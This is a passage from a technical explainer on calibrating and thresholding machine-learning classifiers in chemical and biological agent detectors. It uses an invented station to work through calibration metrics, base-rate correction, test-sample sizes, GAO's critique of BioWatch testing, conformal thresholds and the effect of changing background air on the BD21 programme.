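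Both measures barely reflect the errors that matter at the invented station. Suppose its classifier is well calibrated except for the highest-scoring reading each day, to which it assigns an attack probability of 100%. About one in 400,000 of these readings is actually an attack. They make up 0.14% of the year's total, so the ECE is 0.14%, which equals the best result in Guo and colleagues' comparison of classifiers and corrections. Ten equal bins would not help the owner choose a threshold either, because the attack probabilities at which the alarm might reasonably sound, between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million, all lie in the lowest bin.

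The Brier score has a similar fault. *The problem with the Brier score* compares forecasts of zero and one in four for an event with a true probability of one in ten. Their expected scores are 0.100 and 0.1125. Lower scores are better, so the forecast that rules the event out ranks higher. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) also warns that the score favours naive systems when one class is rare. At the station, a classifier that always returned zero would have a Brier score of about 4 billionths. Using the station's sensor perfectly would improve that score by only about 1%.

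Analysts have proposed several remedies, but none is complete. One is the stratified Brier score, which averages the attack readings and the clean readings separately. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits it to Wallace and Dahabreh, who found that classifiers can understate the probability of a rare class even when their overall calibration looks good. The stratified score works on a test set with a fair share of attacks, but it fails on the station's true probabilities because even a correct detector gives almost every attack a probability near zero. Logarithmic loss, another common measure, heavily penalises a classifier that gives a real event a probability near zero, but Lane points out that a single mislabelled reading can dominate the result.

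The owner can check whether a detector overstates probabilities without waiting for an attack. If the detector is calibrated, its outputs over a year add up to the expected number of attacks, which at the station is 0.001. If the owner trained the classifier on equal numbers of attack and background readings and read its outputs as probabilities, they would add up to about 6,500 attacks a year. The check cannot reveal probabilities that are too low, because the owner already expects a year without attacks.

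### How raw scores go wrong

The direction of the error depends on the learning method. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, compared ten methods on eight problems. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, pushed probabilities towards the middle. Naive Bayes pushed them towards 0 and 1 because it treats every measurement as independent evidence, even when measurements are related. The small neural networks of the time needed no correction.

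Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues found that larger networks were less well calibrated. On a standard set of images in 100 categories, a five-layer network from the 1990s had an ECE of 4.9% and a 110-layer network had one of 16.5%, although the newer network was more accurate. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. Size alone does not determine calibration, however, and Lane cites later work in which some of the newest networks were among the best calibrated.

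Calibration gets worse when one class is rare. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) simulated classifiers trained on 1,000 examples and found that their probabilities became more inflated as one class became rarer. Wallace and Dahabreh found that probabilities for the rare class were too low, so a developer has to measure each classifier's error rather than apply a standard discount.

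### Three ways to correct the scores

Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling convert a trained classifier's scores into probabilities without changing the classifier. Each needs a calibration set of labelled readings, with and without agent, that were not used in training. If the classifier separates its training examples perfectly, a correction fitted to those examples would turn every score into 0 or 1.

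Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve:

1. Run the classifier on the calibration set and record its raw output z for each reading, before any conversion to a number between 0 and 1.
2. Find the two numbers a and b that make the observed labels most likely under the formula q = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)).
3. Apply the formula to every new reading and use q as the probability.

The original method also replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets, which stops the curve from becoming too steep when data are scarce. With 100 agent readings, for example, the target for agent is 101/102, or about 0.99.

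The curve assumes that the log odds rise linearly with z. This is exactly true of the station's invented scores because the attack and background distributions have the same spread. If attack scores varied half as much as background scores, the true relationship would be curved, and a line fitted mainly to middling scores could be far off at the high scores that trigger the alarm.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability:

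1. Sort the calibration readings by score and write 1 for agent and 0 for clean air.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, replace both with their average.
3. Repeat, merging groups as needed, until the values never fall.

If six readings in order are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, isotonic regression averages the third and fourth, which are out of order, to give 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The resulting step function can fit any rising curve, but it also fits chance variation. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases. Platt scaling did better with fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases, and isotonic regression did as well or better with 1,000 or more.

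Those numbers are too low for a detector that alarms very rarely. If the station's threshold is set to give one false alarm a day, only one or two of a thousand clean-air readings would exceed it. Above the highest clean reading in the calibration set, the staircase gives a probability of exactly 1, which a later correction for the base rate cannot lower.

Temperature scaling fits a single number:

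1. Record the classifier's raw outputs on the calibration set.
2. Find the number T, called the temperature, that makes the labels most likely when every raw output is divided by T.
3. Divide each new output by T before converting it to a probability.

For a two-class network, setting the temperature T to 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so a stated probability of 99% becomes 91%. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the 110-layer network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. A far more flexible correction overfitted the calibration set and raised the ECE to 25.5%. Fitting T alone takes less data than fitting two parameters or a step function, but it can only move the odds toward or away from even. It cannot correct for a change in base rate, which requires multiplying all the odds by the same factor.

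All three methods rely on calibration readings that resemble those the detector will take in use. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes earlier research that found accuracy and calibration deteriorate when the data change. Readings from a clean laboratory are therefore a poor calibration set for a street detector.

An owner who sets the threshold by a limit on false alarms does not need calibrated scores. A correction that preserves the order of the scores does not change the ROC curve, so the owner can count how many clean-air readings exceed each raw score. The owner does need calibration to compare a score with 1 / (1 + R), adjust for a change in the threat or combine the score with other evidence.

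### Correcting for the base rate

Developers cannot train a detector on attacks in their natural proportion, because the training set would need about 263 million clean readings for each attack. They use an artificial mix instead, often half attacks and half clean readings. With an even mix, even perfectly calibrated probabilities are correct only if half of all readings come from attacks.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the correction. Multiply the probability of each class by its base rate in use divided by its base rate in training, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With two classes this becomes:

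Corrected odds = classifier's odds × (odds of attack in use / odds of attack in training)

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of attack and clean-air samples returns a score of 0.99, which corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. Because the training odds were even, 99 is also the likelihood ratio, meaning that such a score is 99 times as common in attacks as in clean air. The odds of attack at the station are about 3.8 in a billion per decision. Multiplying those odds by 99 gives a probability of attack of about 4 in 10 million.

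A commander who already put the chance of attack at 20% would read the same output as a 96% probability of attack, because odds of 1 to 4 multiplied by 99 are about 25 to 1. If intelligence indicated that an attack on the station was 100 times as likely as before, the owner could multiply the odds by 100 without retraining anything.

The formula also shows which raw score the station should use as its threshold.

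| Cost ratio | Likelihood ratio needed | Score from a classifier trained on equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,628 | 0.9996 |
| 1 million | 263 | 0.996 |
| 10 million | 26 | 0.96 |
| 263 million | 1 | 0.50 |

A default threshold of 0.5 is right only if a missed attack is 263 million times as bad as a false alarm. At the station, it would produce about 12 false alarms a day. Software that rounds scores to two decimals would print 1.00 for both of the top two rows, even though the evidence in one is ten times as strong as in the other. The detector should therefore store the odds or their logarithm.

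The correction assumes that only the proportions of attack and clean air have changed, and that attack readings and clean readings each look the same as they did in training. Elkan (2001) makes the same assumption in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and proves an equivalent formula. If city air contains diesel exhaust that the training set lacked, the clean readings have changed, and the formula gives a precise but wrong probability.

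Saerens and colleagues also offer a way to estimate an unknown base rate from new, unlabelled readings. The procedure starts from the training proportions, corrects every output, takes the average of the corrected outputs as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In their test on artificial data, the estimate averaged 14.7% when the true share was 10%. That might be good enough to improve a medical classifier, but at the station an error of 4.7 percentage points would be about 12 million times the base rate.

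### Calibrating without attacks

No collection of detector readings from real attacks is large enough to calibrate against. Even a perfect archive would gain attack readings slowly, because only one in 2.6 million of the station's readings that score exactly 0.99 would come from an attack. The owner therefore has to combine information from different sources to estimate the probability.

To estimate the likelihood ratio, the owner can run the detector on site to learn how often clean air produces a given score, but has to rely on laboratories and models for how often an attack would produce it. Some laboratories use real agents. Schaefer and colleagues, at a German university and a military research institute, measured tabun, sarin, soman and cyclosarin. *Detection and Pattern Recognition of Chemical Warfare Agents* used five real agents, but it took five subsets of data points from each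 of its 267 samples, and subsets of the same sample are not independent evidence.

Other developers use harmless stand-ins, called simulants. Liberatore (2025), in *A novel signal processing approach enabled by machine learning*, works with simulants of chemical agents. *Identification and Removal of Pollen Spectral Interference* represents biological agents with mimics such as egg-white protein, measured mainly as dry powders. A simulant can reproduce the property the sensor measures, but testing the simulant alone cannot show how far its scores differ from the agent's.

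Interpreting a detector's scores as probabilities takes a further step when it was trained on computer-generated readings. The detector in *Conditional Generative Framework with Peak-Aware Attention for Robust Chemical Detection under Interferences* was trained on up to 922 synthetic measurements and tested on 676 real ones. More synthetic data generally improved its accuracy, but accuracy on real mixtures of six chemicals doesn't establish how often a thin, drifting cloud of agent would produce each score.

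A very high likelihood ratio from a laboratory can also be an artefact. *Integrated PM–MOX–Thermal Sensing for Monitoring Bioaerosol Dynamics in Controlled Indoor Environments* reports perfect or nearly perfect separation of microbial cultures, in several cases from air pressure alone. All 21 of its models used pressure. These readings probably reflect the conditions on the day of each measurement more than the microbes, and a likelihood ratio computed from them would not hold in another room.

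The base rate comes from judgement. If the base rate and the likelihood ratio could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the probability behind the station's score of 0.99 could be anywhere from about 4 in a billion to 4 in 100,000. That range is too wide to claim that the probability is calibrated. Separating the two factors is still useful, because engineers can refine the estimate of the likelihood ratio with better tests while intelligence officers revise the base rate, and neither group has to guess the other's number.

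### Building the costs into training

A developer can account for the cost ratio earlier, during training, by penalizing missed attacks more than false alarms. The usual methods are to give attack examples more weight, duplicate them, or delete some of the background examples.

Elkan shows that, for a classifier that alarms at 0.5, multiplying the number or weight of the background examples by 1 / R is in theory exactly equivalent to moving the threshold on a calibrated probability to 1 / (1 + R). He still recommends moving the threshold and leaving the training set as it is, because rebalancing has little effect on the two kinds of learner he studied, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees.

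Detector developers can't follow that advice literally, because they have no natural mix of attacks to preserve. They can still achieve its purpose by choosing a mix that trains well, recording it, and applying the base rate and the cost ratio afterwards. The owner can then change either number in seconds. If the classifier is instead trained with weights that reflect the costs, its output is no longer a probability of attack, and recovering one requires knowing the weights and undoing their effect. Weighting is easier to justify when the classifier is too simple to fit every kind of reading well, because the weights can direct its capacity towards the distinctions that matter most.

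Deleting background examples is the riskiest of the three methods. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested such methods on five small public datasets, none from chemical or biological sensors. In the dataset with 70 background cases for every positive one, deleting background cases until the two classes were equal in number raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.8% to 39.5%. Liu attributes most of this increase to the size of the remaining training set, about 50 cases, because a model trained on another sample of that size did equally badly. But that sample also had equal numbers of each class, so the comparison cannot show how much of the error came from having too little data and how much from the wrong base rate.

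Class weights raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) across the five datasets only from 5.2% to 5.8%. Liu used ensembles of decision trees, which Elkan's analysis suggests are fairly insensitive to weights. A neural network that fully minimised a weighted loss would multiply its predicted odds by the weight, so developers of learned detectors should not expect the effect to be as small.

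Liu examined SMOTE, a method that creates synthetic positive cases by interpolating between real ones. The base rate formula can correct for deleted cases, but it did not correct for SMOTE, because the synthetic cases changed what positives looked like as well as how many there were. Platt scaling on real, held-out data cut the ECE from 6.1% to 2.1%. Developers who train detectors on simulated spectra face the same problem and also need some real agent readings for the final correction.

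### What recent sensor papers measure

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 on learned chemical or biological sensors appear to measure calibration. Most results measure how often the top-ranked label is right. For Raman spectroscopy, which identifies a substance from how its bonds scatter laser light, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Raman Spectroscopy Across Open-Source Datasets* (2026) compares seven models by accuracy and F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of target samples found. *Physics-Aware Self-Supervised Pretraining on Multi-Domain Raman Spectra* (2026) adds the area under the ROC curve, which also does not measure calibration.

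The pattern is similar for the other sensors. *Machine Learning-Driven Data Fusion of Chromatograms, Plasmagrams, and IR Spectra*, which combines ion mobility with infrared measurements, reports that a statistical classifier raised the accuracy of the ion mobility sensor from 0.91 to 0.98 on three compounds. A classifier can be that accurate whether the errors in its stated probabilities are small or large. The bioaerosol study that relied on air pressure also reports accuracy, F1 and the area under the curve.

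*Reevaluating Convolutional Neural Networks for Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes the confidence of networks that identify minerals from Raman spectra as well calibrated. Its evidence is the average gap between a network's two highest probabilities, which was 0.46 on raw spectra and 0.38 on cleaned ones. That gap measures how decisive a network is. A network whose top two probabilities were always 0.70 and 0.24 would have a gap of 0.46 whether it was right 70% of the time or 40%.

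Measuring calibration would take little extra work, since a developer who has computed accuracy already has the scores and labels. *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models* gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and a reliability diagram for every breast cancer classifier it tests. Sensor developers could report both for their test set and state its mix of samples, so that a buyer could correct for the base rate.

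The omission matters more when operators can see the classifier's scores. *Interpreting chemical detection alarms with live analysis of ML algorithms* (Riley, Deshpande and colleagues, 2022) describes a display, built by the team, that shows a classifier's confidence beside the alarm of an ion mobility detector so that users can discount false alarms. If such a display at the station showed the raw 99% from a classifier trained on equal numbers of attack and non-attack samples, it would overstate the probability of attack by a factor of about 2.6 million.

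## How well the error rates are known, and when a detector should decline to decide

The threshold calculations so far have treated the detector's error rates as known. In practice they are estimates from a limited number of tests, so the true rates may be better or worse than the figures on the data sheet. Separately, a single reading can be ambiguous if its score is about as common in diesel exhaust as in a thin cloud of agent. More testing narrows the range of possible error rates, but it doesn't resolve an ambiguous reading, because exhaust and agent would still produce the same score.

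### Counting tests without an error

Suppose a laboratory releases agent 20 times and the detector sounds every time. The observed detection rate is 100%, but a detector that catches only 90% of releases would also detect 20 in a row about 12% of the time. To rule out a given error rate with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials that a detector with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of making no errors.

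If the true error rate is r, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

*Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an equivalent formula for both detection and false alarms. When r is small, n is about 3 / r.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Error rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no error |
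|---|---|---|
| At least 90% detection | 10% | 29 releases |
| At least 95% detection | 5% | 59 releases |
| At least 99% detection | 1% | 299 releases |
| At most one false alarm a day at the station | 1 in 720 | About 2,160 attack-free decisions |
| At most one false alarm a year at the station | 1 in 262,800 | About 787,000 attack-free decisions |

The station makes 720 decisions a day, so 2,160 decisions take three days and 787,000 take about three years. To collect them, the owner only has to leave the detector running, whereas each test release needs agent or a substitute, a chamber and a crew.

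To support a detection rate of 95% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 59 releases if the detector misses none and 93 if it misses one. In an example from Gilliam and colleagues, a detector is right in 29 of 30 trials. This result supports a detection rate above 85% with 95% confidence, but a rate above 95% with only 44% confidence.

*Overview of Performance Standards for Biological Threat Agent Assays* (Beck, Coates and colleagues, 2018) describes the US military's standard for DNA tests that look for anthrax in air samples. A test can meet the standard by detecting 20,000 spores per filter in at least 95 of 96 attempts. The standard requires much less evidence that the test does not react to related bacteria. The laboratory tries each of 14 related bacteria once, at ten times that concentration, and runs 96 more attempts only if the test reacts. A single negative result rules out, at 95%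 confidence, only a reaction rate above 95%. It is still informative, because with so much DNA present the test should react either nearly always or hardly ever. But related bacteria outside the panel of 14 can still set off the test, as happened with BioWatch.

### Successive readings share the same air

The formula assumes that trials are independent and that the error rate stays constant. Air readings two minutes apart are not independent, because a dust cloud that hangs over the station for an hour affects 30 of them. In the extreme case, where all 30 readings in each hour agree, the station gets only 24 independent readings a day and needs 90 days to collect 2,160. It would need 90 years to collect enough to support a false positive rate of one in 262,800.

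The owner can avoid part of this problem by counting a run of alarms from one cloud as a single false alarm, which is reasonable if people respond to the run only once. Three days without an alarm then support a claim of at most one run a day, provided that runs begin independently. Over longer periods, runs don't begin independently, because pollen has a season and a building site may operate for months. Three days without an alarm in January are therefore poor evidence about May, and a tester with a fixed number of days should spread them over the year.

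Adding detectors helps less than it seems to. A hundred detectors collect three years of readings in 11 days, but if they are all in one city, the readings cover only 11 days of its weather.

The Joint Biological Tactical Detection System is a portable US military detector. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, the programme ran detectors for 6,739 hours, or about 281 days, in industrial, agricultural, urban and maritime surroundings to look for false detections. Even with no false alarms, that much testing would have supported a claim of no more than one every 94 days. If the hours were divided equally among the four environments, the claim for each would have been no better than one every 23 days. DOT&E also reports that the false alarm rate missed its requirement in certain environments. Outsiders may never see the final figures, because DOT&E's *Joint Biological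 Tactical Detection System (JBTDS)* says that the report on the last operational test will be classified.

When false alarms are frequent, their rate is easy to measure once the detector is in service. At one a day, the station would record about 365 in a year, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10% if the alarms were independent. The detection rate has to come from tests instead.

### What test releases can establish

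A detector that always catches a dense cloud may miss a thin one. The National Academies' *Evaluating Detector Signals*, an appendix on testing biological detectors, describes an S-shaped curve in which the probability of detection falls gradually with concentration. Fifty-nine successful releases therefore support a claim of 95% detection only at the concentration tested and, presumably, at higher ones. A laboratory would need 1,180 releases without a miss to support the same claim for each of five agents in each of four kinds of background.

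Repeating a biased test also doesn't correct the bias. The National Academies give the example of a DNA detector that needs 20 copies of an organism's genome. The detector counts both live and dead organisms, but the test's reference instrument counts only live ones. The laboratory keeps halving the concentration until the detector stops responding.

| Test material | Lowest live concentration that sets off the detector |
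|---|---|
| Live organisms only | 32 |
| Two live for each dead | 16 |
| One live for each dead pair | 8 |
| One live for each dead pair, plus a related contaminant | 4 |

The same detector appears eight times as sensitive in the last row as in the first. Repeating the test a thousand times with the same material would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error. To correct it, the National Academies propose varying the proportion of live to dead organisms, which lets the tester calculate how much each contributes to the response.

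Carrano and colleagues point out that after a test release outdoors, it is hard to establish how much agent was in each sample the sensor took. If the sensor does not alarm, it may have missed the agent, or the cloud may have passed to one side.

### BioWatch and the size of attack it can detect

Homeland Security officials told GAO that BioWatch could detect attacks large enough to make 10,000 people ill. GAO examined the four main tests behind the system and found that none could support that statement.

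| Test | What it measured | Test material | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dugway Proving Ground, 2013 | Sensitivity of one collector and the laboratory analysis | Killed forms of four of the five agents, in a chamber | Airborne material that can reduce sensitivity; decay on the filter over 24 hours |
| Dugway Proving Ground, 2013 | Losses in washing the filter and extracting DNA | Killed forms of four of the five agents | The rest of the system |
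| Edgewood Chemical Biological Center, 2010 | Share of particles collected and washed off the filter | An anthrax simulant and synthetic particles, in a chamber | The other four agents; the DNA analysis |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, several years | Sensitivity and specificity of the PCR tests | DNA, with no aerosol | Collection and extraction; organisms outside the test panel |

Some of these gaps were unavoidable. Nobody can release live anthrax in a city, and at the time no chamber could safely hold both the agent and the full collector. Homeland Security compared live and killed agent only in the PCR step. It also commissioned an outdoor demonstration, in which the system detected a simulant for one agent. The demonstration could not yield a detection rate, because it used a different PCR test from the one for the real agent and the testers did not vary the concentration systematically.

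The network's detection rate depends on where the attacker releases the agent, how the wind carries it and where the collectors stand, so even a perfect measurement of one collector would not be enough to determine it. Homeland Security used computer models to estimate the network's rate. According to GAO, one set of models used a range of hypothetical sensitivities and assumed that the collectors were in the best possible places. Another set, used to choose sites for collectors, took its sensitivity from a 2004 test of an earlier version of the system, for one agent.

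The models also used a single figure for how infectious each agent is, although the figure for anthrax comes from experiments on other primates. If anthrax is more infectious than assumed, a smaller release, which is harder to detect, can make 10,000 people ill, and the models would overstate BioWatch's ability to catch attacks that harm that many people. If anthrax is less infectious, they would understate that ability.

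GAO also objected to the programme's preferred measure, the "fraction of population protected", which gives more weight to attacks that infect more people. For example, one attack might infect 100,000 people and another, equally likely, 10,000. A network that always detects the larger attack and detects the smaller one half the time scores about 95% on this measure, but its chance of detecting an attack of at least 10,000 casualties is 75%. A public health programme should give more weight to larger attacks, so the measure is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether BioWatch meets the objective its officials stated.

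GAO therefore asked for performance requirements, an assessment of BioWatch against them, and a full account of the uncertainties, with confidence intervals where possible and expert judgement elsewhere. Homeland Security agreed to all of this but disputed GAO's reasons. It replied that it already understood the uncertainties well enough and would collect them in one document by the end of April 2016. It also maintained that its preferred measure linked the test results to attacks, but GAO answered that officials had declined to explain how when asked. NPR (2015) reported that a spokesman called BioWatch "a critical part of our nation's defense" and said the department did not accept all of GAO's characterizations.

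GAO wanted the department to state the remaining uncertainty, not to remove all of it, which the department rightly said no test could do. GAO also identified tests that would have reduced the uncertainty. The National Research Council's *Review of Testing and Evaluation Methodology for Biological Point Detectors* (2005) had suggested that, under some conditions, testers could predict a system's response to live agent by combining tests of its components with simulant tests of the whole system. The council recommended testing in realistic environments and favoured killed strains of related organisms as simulants, which testers can use in more realistic settings. The Dugway test of the whole system did not use them.

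GAO later closed the recommendation as "not implemented". By then Homeland Security had sponsored workshops and several laboratory assessments of BioWatch, and had turned to planning its replacement. Modelled detection rates for the network, such as the 42% for outdoor attacks in the Institute for Defense Analyses' study, are therefore best treated as estimates with wide, unstated margins of error. The programme has, however, checked its false positives against hundreds of thousands of real filters.

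### Setting a threshold from past scores

An owner with a limited set of test releases can use conformal prediction, a family of methods that turns past scores into a guarantee about the next one. It doesn't require calibrated scores or any assumption about the shape of their distribution. To keep the miss rate at or below a target α, the owner proceeds as follows:

1. Collect scores from n attack readings that played no part in training.
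2. Sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate α × (n + 1) and round down to a whole number k.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, and alarm at that score or above.

With 199 releases and a target of 5%, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If k is 0, the detector has to alarm at everything. For a 5% target, this happens when there are fewer than 19 releases.

The method works because a new attack reading is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions among the old scores, so its chance of falling below the k-th lowest is at most k / (n + 1), which is no more than α. This requires the old and new readings to be exchangeable, meaning that only chance distinguishes them. Releases in a chamber are not exchangeable with an attack in a street, so a threshold set from chamber data guarantees a miss rate only for more releases in that chamber. The guarantee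 also no longer holds if the background changes after calibration.

Even when the readings are exchangeable, the guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the owner might have collected. With 19 releases and a 5% target, the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. The miss rate then averages 5% or less, but it exceeds 5% in up to 38% of such calibration sets and exceeds 10% in up to 14%. With 59 releases and the threshold still at the lowest score, the chance that the miss rate exceeds 5% falls to under 5%. This is the same calculation that gave 59 in the earlier table.

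An owner who wants to minimise expected loss can rely on a guarantee that holds on average, because expected loss depends only on the average error rates. A buyer deciding whether to accept a particular detector needs a guarantee for that detector, which requires a larger sample.

### Two studies from other fields

Two recent studies have tried these methods on cameras rather than air sensors. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), Sandireddy tested two publicly available detectors on 4,306 images. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Sandireddy then set conformal thresholds on half the images and measured the errors on the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits. The average miss rate met the target every time. The false alarm rate depended on the detector and on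 how it combined evidence within an image.

| Target miss rate | False alarms on images without fire or smoke |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| 5% | 1.2% to 3.0% |
| 1% | 6.7% to 21.9% |

Reducing the target miss rate from 5% to 1% multiplied false alarms by at least four, and by more than eleven in the worst case. Some images with a tiny fire or faint smoke scored zero, so the only way to catch them was to alarm at almost everything. A chemical detector would face the same problem with clouds too thin to affect its sensor. At the station, a false positive rate of 6.7% would mean 48 false alarms a day.

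The guarantee also covered all the positive images together, not each kind. With a 5% target and the usual scoring rule, the detectors caught about 99% of images showing both fire and smoke but only 91 to 92% of those showing smoke alone. An owner who calibrated on a mixture of dense and thin clouds could likewise meet an overall target while missing too many thin ones. Calibrating separately for each agent and concentration would prevent this, but each combination would need its own set of releases.

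*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, August 2026) limits false alarms instead of misses. Deng sets the threshold for detecting defects in manufactured parts using the scores of normal parts. The guarantee is the stricter kind, which holds with 95% confidence instead of on average. Guaranteeing a false positive rate of at most 1% requires at least 299 normal samples, and 0.1% requires at least 2,995. The study had 150, so the lowest limit it could guarantee was 1.98%.

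This approach suits air detectors better than a guaranteed miss rate does, because the owner can collect clean readings on site. But Deng warns that samples from the same batch are not independent and that the threshold may fail when conditions change.

The detection rate can also be very uncertain even when the limit on false alarms is sound. Deng repeated one experiment with three different splits of the data, each with its own normal samples for building the detector and setting the threshold. The area under the ROC curve varied by only about 0.006, while the share of small defects detected ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. The experiment had only 33 defects, but all three runs used the same ones, so the difference in detection came from the normal samples.

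### Readings unlike any in training

A classifier trained to separate nerve agent from exhaust will also return a score for a disinfectant that was not in its training data. The score may be close to 0 or 1, but it is not good evidence either way, because the error rates were measured without any similar readings. A separate check can flag such readings by measuring how far each one lies from the training data.

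Some of Deng's detectors work on this principle. They store numerical descriptions of small patches from images of normal parts. For a new image, they measure the distance from each patch to the closest stored one and use the largest distance as the score. An air detector could store spectra of clean air, known interferents and known agents, and treat a new spectrum as unfamiliar if its distance from the nearest stored one exceeds a cutoff. With 299 independent readings of familiar kinds, the owner could set a cutoff that, with 95% confidence, wrongly flags at most 1% of such readings.

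There is no such guarantee for the share of unfamiliar substances that the check would catch, because that share depends on what the substances are and how the software measures distance. At the same nominal limit on false alarms, Deng's detectors flagged between 9% and 71% of small defects, depending on the detector and the type of image. The check does not protect against near neighbours, because a substance that matches a known agent in everything the sensor measures would not look unfamiliar.

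An unfamiliar reading could also come from an attack, since a new agent, or a known one mixed with smoke, could lie as far from the training data as a new disinfectant. Software that treats every unfamiliar reading as clean air would miss such an attack, while software that treats it as an attack would raise an alarm whenever a new cleaning product came into use. The alternative is a third output, "undetermined", for when the detector declines to choose.

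When a detector gives familiar material a middling score, its owner can estimate how much more often that score occurs in attacks than in clean air, and choose a suitably mild response. Carrano and colleagues proposed a lower "trigger" threshold for this purpose. An undetermined reading comes from unfamiliar material, so the owner has no such estimate, and moving the threshold does not help.

### What "undetermined" costs

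Every undetermined reading requires a response, such as taking a second sample or looking at a camera. If the station's check flags 1% of ordinary readings, that makes seven responses a day, or about 2,600 a year. If each costs a hundredth as much as a false alarm, together they cost as much as 26 false alarms a year. At a cost ratio of one million and one attack in 1,000 years, raising the detection rate by one percentage point is worth as much as preventing ten false alarms a year. The undetermined output would therefore have to raise the detection rate by 2.6 points, or prevent 26 of the station's 76 yearly false alarms, to offset this cost.

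The value of an "undetermined" result also depends on how quickly staff can resolve the doubt. If the follow-up takes an hour, it comes too late for masks to help, and the result protects people in the station little better than no alarm would.

Developers can make a detector look better by leaving undetermined readings out of its error rates. If 100 test releases produce 76 alarms, 16 silences and 8 undetermined readings, counting only the 92 decided cases gives a detection rate of 83%. The rate is 76% if staff ignore the undetermined readings, and 84% if they resolve all of them correctly and in time. A buyer needs all three counts, for both test releases and clean air.

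A software fault needs its own signal, as the M8A1's flat batteries did. In one of Deng's runs, the software divided by zero and produced scores that were infinite or "not a number". In most programming languages, testing whether "not a number" exceeds a threshold returns false, so an alarm based on such a score would stay silent whatever was in the air. Deng reported the run as undefined and kept it in the count of attempts. If a fielded detector showed "undetermined" for this fault, staff would sample the air instead of repairing the detector.

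## Learned detectors when the background air changes: the BD21 programme

A detector's error rate applies to the air in which it was measured. After installation, the air, the detector and the threat may change, while the threshold stays where the owner set it. Machine learning researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the readings a classifier receives in use follow a different distribution from the ones its developers used to train it and choose its threshold.

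Distribution shift affects hand-written rules, but learned classifiers are more exposed to it because training picks up any pattern that separates the examples, including one that holds only in a single place or season. Background air offers many such patterns. According to GAO, it varies with climate, building density, time of day, weather, animal populations, farming, construction and factory emissions, among other things. The Pentagon's portable biological detector failed to meet its false alarm requirement in some environments.

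### How each change moves the error rates

Suppose the invented station starts with the threshold that gives one false alarm a day and catches 90% of attacks. The table shows how five invented changes would affect the station's performance. The last column gives the detection rate if the owner then resets the threshold to bring false alarms back to one a day.

| Change | False alarms | Detection rate | Detection rate after re-setting |
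|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 a day | 90% | 90% |
| Season: pollen raises every score by 1 | 17 a day | 99% | 90% |
| New interferent: a generator near the inlet runs one hour a week, with an average score of 5 | 5 a day on average | 90% | 7% |
| Moved sensor: all scores vary 1.5 times as much at the new site | 17 a day | 80% | 44% |
| Ageing hardware: a weakening lamp lowers every score by 1 | 1 every six weeks | 61% | 90% |
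| New threat: an agent raises the average score by 3 instead of 4.27 | 1 a day | 50% | 50% |

The pollen season is the easiest change to correct. Pollen adds to every reading, including those taken during an attack, so the gap between the two distributions stays the same. Raising the threshold by 1 restores both original rates.

The owner should move the generator or the inlet, or retrain the classifier on readings of the exhaust, rather than raise the threshold. The exhaust scores higher than most attacks, so a threshold high enough to exclude it would also exclude nearly all the attacks.

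At the new site, both distributions are wider and overlap more, so the ROC curve is worse and no threshold can restore the old performance.

The weakening lamp is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. Complaints about false alarms nearly stop, but the detector misses almost four in ten attacks. As a real lamp weakened, the gap between attack and clean-air scores would probably also narrow, so resetting the threshold would not recover the full 90%.

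The new threat changes only the attack scores, so it does not appear in the station's records. The owner can learn about it only from intelligence or laboratory tests.

### BD21: the old sensors with a new algorithm

Homeland Security first tried to speed up BioWatch with triggers in the Biodetection Technology Enhancement programme, which it cancelled in September 2018 because of cost and false alarms. The successor programme, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), began in 2019. Officials saw no significant advance in trigger technology, so they kept the same kind of sensor and changed how they processed its signal.

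A commercial trigger comes with a built-in rule for sounding its alarm. BD21 would bypass that rule and send the sensor's signal to a central algorithm, together with weather data. The algorithm, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory was developing, would look for an anomaly, meaning a departure from the normal air at that site. GAO describes the intended sequence:

1. The sensors monitor the air continuously, and the algorithm reports an anomaly within about two minutes.
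2. The report starts a collector, which draws air through a filter for about 15 minutes.
3. First responders arrive and test the sample with a portable device. If it is positive, they can seal vents or keep people out, about an hour and a half after the anomaly at the earliest.
4. A laboratory checks the sample by PCR.

Homeland Security hoped to have a laboratory answer in 4 to 9 hours, compared with 12 to 36 for BioWatch.

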